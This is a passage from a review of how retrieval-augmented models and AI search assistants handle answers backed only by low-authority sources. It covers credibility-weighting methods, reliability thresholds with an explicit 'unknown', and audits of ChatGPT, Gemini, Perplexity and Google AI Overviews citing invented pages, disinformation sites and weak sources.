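These weighting methods share the weakness that they can't change the ranking when all the sources are equally unreliable, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Suppose three forum pages have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the question, and each has a reliability of 0.3. Their scores become 0.27, 0.24 and 0.21, so a program that keeps the top two passages keeps the same two as before.

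Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon came close to demonstrating this when they repeated part of their test with values of λ that were closer together. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.50 to 0.80 when the highest and lowest values differed by 0.65, but only to 0.55 when they differed by 0.25. If all the values were equal, the share mathematically would not change.

A weighted vote has the same problem when there is only one candidate answer. RA-RAG gives a source a negative weight when it agrees with the winning answers less than 1/N of the time, but a lone candidate with a negative total still wins because no other total is larger. CrAM discards the absolute level of the document scores when it rescales them. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best of three low-scoring documents keeps its full attention.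 If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

If CrAM used the raw scores, it could reduce attention to all the documents when all of them are weak. Suppose the documents receive 60% of a head's attention and the rest of the prompt receives 40%. Multiplying the documents' share by a raw score of 0.3 reduces it to 0.18 out of a new total of 0.58, or 31%. But this would probably make the model rely more on its memory rather than decline to answer.

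The table shows how close each method's tests came to the low-authority-only case.

| Method | Worst evidence in the tests | How it can answer "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility labels (Pan and colleagues) | 90% irrelevant or 75% fake documents | It can't |
| Divide-Then-Align | No passage with the right answer | Learned in training |
| ERA | No passage with the right answer | Learned in training |
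| Source-aware reranking | 10 misleading documents among 120 | It can't, because it only ranks documents |
| CrAM | Three false documents among seven | It can't |
| RA-RAG | Seven unreliable sources among nine | Only if the documents don't support the answer |
| CrEst | 80% of documents altered | It can't |

Only the two preference-training methods were both regularly given sets of entirely useless passages and had a way to decline them. They count passages as useless when the right answer is absent, which a deployed system can't check.

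### A threshold and an explicit "unknown"

An absolute threshold can reject every document because it doesn't depend on how the documents compare with one another. If the minimum reliability is 0.6, three pages with a reliability of 0.3 all fail. The threshold has to apply to reliability alone, not to a score that combines reliability with similarity. With the values of λ above, a forum post with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.38, while a government table with a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.36. A cutoff of 0.37 on the combined score would keep the forum post and remove the government table.

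Removing the documents isn't enough, because the model can still answer from memory. When Deng and colleagues gave their three models no documents at all, the models answered only 7% to 21% of the questions in one collection correctly. The software therefore has to produce the "unknown" itself. A system could do so in four steps:

1. Look up the reliability of each retrieved document's source.
2. Remove every document below the threshold.
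3. If none is left, return "unknown" without calling the model.
4. Otherwise, have the model answer, and return "unknown" if the remaining documents don't support what it wrote.

The last step is necessary because an authoritative page may pass the threshold without containing the answer. If retrieval returns the forum post and a county page about the bridge's history, the threshold removes only the post. The model might then guess a weight limit from memory. RA-RAG's support check would catch the guess, since the county page gives no limit. The threshold is still needed because the support check can't reject the forum post.

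None of these papers tested this combination. Two compared their methods with simply removing low-scoring documents, but without an automatic "unknown". In Deng and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8B answered 64.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with only the four good passages, which is what perfect removal would have left. Removal based on GPT-3.5's scores gave 57.7%, so errors in the scores lowered accuracy by almost seven points. Pan and colleagues found that removing documents with low labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy on time-sensitive questions from 67.3% to 76.9% but lowered it on the polluted news from 40.8% to 29.1%. One possible reason for the drop is that their labels combined relevance with reliability, so the filter may have removed genuine articles too.

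The software could also use two thresholds. It would let the model answer plainly above the higher one and return "unknown" below the lower one. Between the two, it would add a fixed warning that names the kind of source, such as "An anonymous forum post gives this figure, and no official source was found." Because the software would add the warning, it would appear even if the model didn't generate one.

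### Who sets the scores and what they cost

Most of these scores aren't probabilities, which limits how reliable a threshold based on them can be. A λ of 0.40 for user posts doesn't mean that 40% of them are right. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their values as reasonable assumptions for health information and didn't check them against an independent measure, so comparing 0.40 with c/(1 + c) would be meaningless.

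RA-RAG's estimates come closer to a probability. In one test, it used Google News to check claims by two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news. It estimated their reliability at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, and the actual figures were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. These are good estimates, but a system with a threshold of 0.7 would have wrongly rejected the X account. Hwang and colleagues also warn that the method is hard to apply to specialized topics, where there are few other sources to compare. The Vessing Bridge is such a topic. A developer could use the forum's record on other questions instead, but an anonymous user's posts about bridges may be much more or less reliable than the forum's average.

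Scores based on source type work for new sources but can rate them too low. With the values of λ above, a source of unknown type gets 0.35, less than a user post. If a county moved its register to a new website, the register could score below the forum until somebody updated the list. Such scores also depend on accurate metadata. In one of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's tests, misleading documents were harder to keep out when they were falsely labeled as coming from high-reliability sources.

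Copied documents can also inflate the scores. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon include an optional step that multiplies the λ of each of a document's three nearest neighbors by its similarity to the document, then adds a tenth of the total to the document's own λ. Four identical forum posts, each with a λ of 0.40, would rise to 0.52 and pass a threshold of 0.5 that a single post would fail.

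A strict threshold also loses correct answers. Suppose 70 of 100 questions have an authoritative source and the other 30 have only anonymous posts, which are right 60% of the time. A system that declines those 30 avoids 12 wrong answers and loses 18 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. A single threshold for all subjects will therefore be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. Services restricted to chosen sources set their threshold when they choose the sources, before anyone asks a question.

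## Tests and audits of public search assistants

Companies rarely disclose how their search assistants choose and weigh sources, so outside researchers have to ask the assistants questions and examine the replies. Most of these audits use real topics, on which the web has both good and bad pages. An experiment published in October 2026 came much closer to testing what happens when only low-authority sources are available, because it used topics the researchers had invented.

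### Invented topics with one page each

Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless claims and terms and published a single web page about each. One page explained why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones" as spaces without sensors or tracking. The pages looked like professional articles, but the people and organizations they described don't exist, and no other site supported the claims.

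The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which gave 504 responses.

| What the response did with the page | Responses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated its content and linked to it | 144 | 28.6% |
| Repeated its content without a link | 5 | 1.0% |
| Linked to it without repeating its content | 7 | 1.4% |
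| Neither | 348 | 69.0% |

The page's content therefore appeared in 149 responses (31% of the total). Of these, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, for example that nobody had confirmed the claim or that the site wasn't official. The other 109, or 22% of all responses, had no warning.

The user's tone made more difference to the warnings than to whether the page appeared. There were 168 responses for each tone.

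| Tone of the question | Page appeared | Content repeated with a warning | Content repeated without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excited | 57 | 14 | 41 |
| Neutral | 52 | 8 | 42 |
| Skeptical | 47 | 18 | 26 |

The differences in the first column of figures are small enough to be due to chance. But when a response repeated the page, a skeptical question made the odds of a warning 2.59 times the average for the three tones. Neutral questions drew the fewest warnings, and people with no reason to be suspicious will probably ask neutral questions. Even when the question was skeptical, 15% of responses repeated the page without a warning.

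The three assistants used the pages about equally often, but Gemini added a warning to only 18% of the responses that repeated content from them, compared with 31% for Sonar Pro and 33% for ChatGPT. Warnings were more common than average on legal topics but not on health topics, although a mistake about health can do at least as much harm.

The pages also differed in how visible they were to search engines. The least visible ones never appeared in a response, and without them the overall share rises from 31% to 42%. Visibility is different from authority, because a page that is easy to find can still have an unknown author. None of the 56 pages had real authority, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistants would have treated a government page differently.

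The 348 responses without the page were not necessarily abstentions, and the researchers didn't classify them as such. Of these, 135 were responses to questions about the least visible pages, which the assistant probably never found. Before publishing any pages, the researchers had asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics. It denied the invented claim or term in 17 replies and related it to a real concept in the other six, three of which also contained unsupported claims. A response without the page could therefore be a refusal, a sensible answer about something similar, or a new mistake.

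That earlier check tested the no-answer case, and ChatGPT handled it fairly well. Once the pages were online, ChatGPT repeated their content in 14 of its 56 replies to neutral questions, 11 of them without a warning. Similarly, models in the laboratory tests that declined when a passage had no answer often accepted a doubtful answer when a passage supplied one.

The terms that the researchers coined come closest to the low-authority-only case. Some of the other topics were new names for real concepts, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication, and an assistant could find good pages about those concepts. The questions didn't demand an answer, so the assistants were free to decline, but no question included an instruction about source authority. The closest was an opposite instruction, which described the topic as emerging and asked the assistant to prioritize newer discussions.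 With that instruction, the page appeared in 57 of 168 responses, up from 52, which could again be chance.

### Why an audit of Russian disinformation found lower rates

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 13 questions about false claims. Most of the claims came from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. On 22 April 2025 the researchers asked each chatbot every question eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 responses.

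Only 21 responses (5%) confirmed the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Of those 34, four used the link to support the claim. Twenty called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation. The remaining ten presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which is a poor hedge because it makes a false claim look genuinely disputed.

The two experiments differ less than their headline figures suggest, partly because they counted different things.

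| | Invented topics | Kremlin-linked claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak page cited, used or listed | 31% | 8% |
| Content passed on without a warning, or link used to support the false claim | 22% | 1% |
| Other evidence on the claim | Usually none | Often news reports or fact-checks |
| Reply required | Any | "Yes" or "no", with an explanation and sources |

The amount of other evidence available probably explains much of the gap. No response to the three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, linked to a Pravda site. All 34 links appeared in responses to the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the links resulted from data voids. Copilot linked to a Pravda site in 28 of its 80 responses to the narrower questions (35%), slightly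 more than the share of responses in which the invented pages appeared. But only five of the 13 questions produced any links to Pravda sites, so different questions could have given a very different rate.

The claims were also easier to doubt. Secret weapons laboratories are implausible, and a chatbot can reasonably answer "no" without finding a page that denies they exist. The Pravda network was already notorious by then, whereas a new website has no reputation to check. Safeguards for political questions may also have helped. Guerra and colleagues suggest safeguards as one possible reason why, in the experiment with invented topics, pages appeared less often when the question presupposed a conspiracy.

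Most of the false confirmations had no visible connection to a weak source. Seventeen of the 21 didn't cite a Pravda site, and about two thirds came from Gemini, which never linked to one. Gemini may have read such a page without citing it, or it may have made the errors without reading one. Blocking Pravda sites might therefore have prevented few of these errors.

The audit can't measure abstention, because the chatbots had to answer "yes" or "no". A "no" could mean the chatbot had found evidence against the claim or only that it had found nothing to support it. The users also gave no instructions about source authority.

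The results also conflict with an earlier NewsGuard report, which found in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. The first two choices make the 33% figure a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, but it is still relevant to obscure questions, on which a user is most likely to get an answer from a weak source.

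### Audits where better sources exist

Audits of well-covered subjects show which sources assistants use when they have a choice. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the Russia–Ukraine war and local issues. In the second half of 2025, they asked four assistants about every claim in six different wordings, with web search switched on. They rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 sites.

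| Assistant | Cited sources rated credible | Cited sources rated non-credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

The rest of the rated sources were of mixed credibility. About one in 50 of GPT-5's citations was to a non-credible source, but it cited 20 sources per conversation on average, so about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. Perplexity cited six sources per conversation, and its sources were more credible.

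These percentages leave out every site that the database doesn't rate. This is a serious gap here because anonymous blogs and new company sites are usually unrated. An assistant could rely on such pages for every local question without lowering its credibility score.

To check whether sources supported the answers, Vykopal and colleagues split each answer into separate factual statements and used a language model to look for support in the answer's cited sources. The share of statements supported by any cited source was 4 to 10 percentage points lower for local claims than for health claims, depending on the assistant. The share supported by a credible source was 18 to 28 points lower. The researchers think credible information on local matters is harder to retrieve. If so, the assistants mostly kept answering, using weaker or unrated sources.

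The audit recorded 20 refusals in 2,400 conversations, all by Qwen Chat. Most of the claims had good evidence against them, so the low refusal rate isn't a failure in itself. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. The refusal count doesn't show whether Qwen declined because of its sources or because the subject was politically sensitive.

The wording of a question had a modest effect at most, as in the experiment with invented topics. When the user seemed to believe the claim rather than want to check it, GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, and the other assistants changed less. The difference was larger when GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, which it did in 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the others. GPT-5 selected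 the mode itself, so those conversations may simply have been about claims with better sources.

Even with authoritative sources available, an assistant can use one that is out of date or doesn't apply. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

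Telling a model to use only official sources wouldn't reliably prevent either mistake, because an official page can be out of date, and one that is correct for England can mislead a reader in Scotland. For these questions, the model has to check the date and place a source covers as well as who published it.

A problem with one-off audits is that an assistant's answer can change from day to day. Guerra and colleagues compared their last two daily runs and found that the page's status (cited, listed or absent) had changed for 14% to 18% of the topics, depending on the assistant. A developer who asks each question once may therefore credit an instruction for a change that would have happened anyway.

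### A company website that wasn't real

A fictional website can look like the best possible source. In the summer of 2026, the journalist Justin Elliott was finishing an investigation of a Texas oil refinery startup when he and his colleagues looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, another company incorporated by the startup's chief executive. Its fictional website described a multinational business with more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil at six sites. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recalls briefly panicking that he had missed a major company.

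The company was legally real, but the business on the website was fictional. Elliott found no trace online of its supposed chief executive or chief technology officer. The company's listed telephone numbers matched those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a gynecology practice. He describes the situation as "an AI-fueled feedback loop" involving the site and Google's unreliable answers.

This is only one case, but it shows a problem with judging authority by the type of source. A company's own website is normally a good source on where the company operates and who runs it. An instruction to prefer primary sources would lead an assistant to this site, and software that scores sources by type might well give it a high score. The lack of independent confirmation was the sign that the site was unreliable. A safer instruction would be to attribute a company's claims about itself to the company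 and to look for a second source, such as a business register or a news report. A register might confirm only that the company exists, which would leave the claim of 850 employees unsupported.

### When Google shows an AI Overview

Google can also decline by leaving out the AI Overview and showing only the ordinary search results. This leaves the user better off than an "unknown" from a chatbot would, because the links are still there. Declining therefore carries a smaller penalty under the scoring rule for abstention, which justifies a higher threshold for answering.

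Google says it shows overviews when they add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in their quality. It says it withholds them on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or rapidly changing topics. These categories could cover breaking news, which often creates a data void, but Google doesn't publish the thresholds it applies.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 to try to infer the rules for when Google shows an overview. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, and it was markedly lower on politically sensitive topics.

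Studies with other sets of queries found much higher rates. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) reports overviews for 84% of questions about baby care and pregnancy. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that Google showed them for 97.0% of 499 English queries and 97.6% of 499 Chinese ones. The Chinese search engine Baidu showed overviews for 82.0% of the Chinese queries but only 4.0% of the English ones. The rate evidently depends heavily on the form and language of the query. The pregnancy figures also show that Google doesn't generally withhold overviews from medical questions, though many of those questions have plenty of reliable sources, so an overview may be appropriate.

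None of these rates shows whether Google withholds an overview when the evidence is weak. To test that, researchers would have to sort the queries by how much reliable material exists, but these studies sorted them by topic, wording or language. An obscure question about the weight limit on the Vessing Bridge, for example, isn't political, explicit or rapidly changing, and it has the form that most often produces an overview. A rule that withholds overviews only on sensitive topics would let the system answer it from a forum post.

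Google may have gone further. In Siegel Family Endowment's interview *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford, who studies search and misinformation at New York University, says that Google has had a policy of leaving out AI summaries when there is a data void or the topic is related to misinformation, but that the policy is shifting. He attributes this caution to companies being easier to blame for their own false statements than for a list of links. That would give Google much more reason to be cautious about subjects that could lead to lawsuits than about a small bridge.

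When an overview is missing, users also can't tell whether Google withheld it because the evidence was poor or because it thought a summary would add nothing. Xu and colleagues found seven searches for which the page's code contained a message, hidden from users, that an overview wasn't available.

Google's warning banners on data-void searches are more informative, because they show the user that there is a problem with the results. But Google applies them inconsistently, according to Alyukov and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study of the banners by Robertson and co-authors. Alyukov and colleagues recommend passing these warnings on to chatbots that use the search results, and note that little is known about whether this already happens. A banner would be a useful signal for an authority instruction, because it would come from a system that had assessed the whole set of results. The model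 could then answer "unknown" or add a warning whenever a banner was present.

Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's overviews were more credible on average than the others on the first page of results, although nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on that page. They also divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% and didn't address the other 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. A source's credibility had little to do with whether the overview reported it correctly, so a system that removed every weak source would still need to check its answers against the remaining ones.

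Users won't catch many of these errors by following the links. In data from March 2025, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people who saw an overview were less likely to click on a result and more likely to end their session, though they may have been asking different kinds of questions. A randomized field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem, and it found that overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Many users will therefore see a warning only if it is in the overview itself.

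### The coverage lost with a vetted archive

A service can avoid most weak sources by answering only from material it has vetted, but this can reduce coverage, as the Icelandic comparison of an expert archive with open web search shows. Reviewers judged that the answer addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations of web answers and 48.5% of evaluations of archive answers. Among the 179 questions for which they reviewed both versions, only the web answer addressed the question in 82 cases, and only the archive answer did in eight.

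About 35% of all web answers had a source flagged as questionable. If the same share applies to the 82 questions that only the web mode answered, restricting the assistant to the archive would have avoided about 29 answers with a questionable source and lost about 53 without one. Many of the 29 may also have been correct, since one questionable source among several was enough to flag an answer. The restriction is worthwhile only if mistakes are fairly harmful, as they might be before a referendum.

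The service could probably recover some of that coverage by commissioning articles on recent developments, where the archive was weakest. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. However, the two sets contain different questions, and the archive's may have been easier.

Another reason for the archive's high rate of "not enough information" replies is that its prompt told the model to say so if the articles didn't contain enough to answer. The web prompt had no such instruction. It allowed other reputable sources when its list of trusted domains wasn't enough, but it didn't say what to do if the search found only blogs and opinion columns. The fact that the model almost never declined to answer when searching the web is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if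 an instruction about source authority came with permission to answer "unknown". Einarsson and colleagues didn't test adding that permission.

Readers could not easily have identified the web answers with questionable sources from the writing. Those answers did not differ significantly from the others in whether they addressed the question, read well in Icelandic or kept to the subject. Reviewers considered 47% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others, but the reviewers had checked the sources, which most users wouldn't do.

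The five social science students who reviewed the answers wrote 77 comments on flagged web sources. In 17 they objected that the outlet was partisan, and in 16 that the page was an opinion piece. In another 15 they asked for a primary source instead of a secondary report. If a primary source was available, the assistant should have found and cited it rather than declined to answer. The students seldom reviewed the same answer, so the study can't show how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

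Some better sources were in the service's own archive, which the researchers had deliberately left off the list of trusted domains. They suggest adding it so that the web mode can use the vetted articles. A service could go further by searching the archive first, using the web only if the archive had nothing, and telling the reader when an answer came from the web. This would keep much of the web's coverage and show the warning only where the reader needed it, but the researchers didn't test it.

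Audit results can be hard to generalize. In the answers that reviewers examined, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The researchers ran the same 287 questions again within a few days of the original run, using the same model and search tool but a different citation format. This time RÚV received 50 citations with the list of trusted domains and 50 without it. The small change in setup thus affected RÚV's citations more than the authority instruction did. Developers should test an instruction in the exact product that people will use, because results from the developer interface or an earlier version may not carry over.

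### What readers come to believe

These audits measure what assistants cite and write, but the harm depends on what people believe afterwards. Rutherford and his colleagues tested this in *From Search Engines to Answer Engines* by comparing Google's traditional search with Perplexity. Participants used one of the two tools to look into articles they were given, some of which contained misinformation.

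An earlier study by the same lab found that searching on Google helped people recognize misinformation when reliable pages were available, but could increase their belief in it when there was a data void. The new experiment found the same pattern with Perplexity, but the increase in belief was much smaller than with Google. Rutherford told Siegel Family Endowment that there was almost no increase among people who used Perplexity effectively.

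The last result is the least certain. People who use a search assistant well may also be better at judging articles, so the tool may not explain the whole effect. Some participants assigned to Perplexity also checked Google, which makes the comparison between the two less clear. The researchers chose Perplexity because the free version of ChatGPT couldn't yet search the web when they began, so the results apply to an early search assistant.

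This does not necessarily contradict Guerra and colleagues' point that a composed answer hides warning signs that a results page would show. They showed that assistants repeat weak sources, but they didn't give anyone an ordinary results page for comparison, so they couldn't show that users would have judged the same sources better for themselves. Also, Rutherford's participants were reading about events that an assistant could partly check against related news, whereas an invented term may have no useful context.

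The results weaken the case for leaving out an AI summary whenever there is a data void. Rutherford points out that a summary could do the most to counter misinformation on these searches. If Google shows only the links, the user still has to judge the weak pages without help. A summary could be better than both the plain list and an unsupported answer if it states who made a claim and that no reliable source confirms it.

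The experiment compared only the two products, so it does not show whether a specific warning would also be better than a bare "unknown". Researchers could test this by giving some participants the forum post's figure with a specific warning, some the reply "unknown", and some the search results alone, then measuring how many believed the figure and how many looked for a better source. The second measure matters because a person who reads "unknown" may search again, find the same forum post and believe it.
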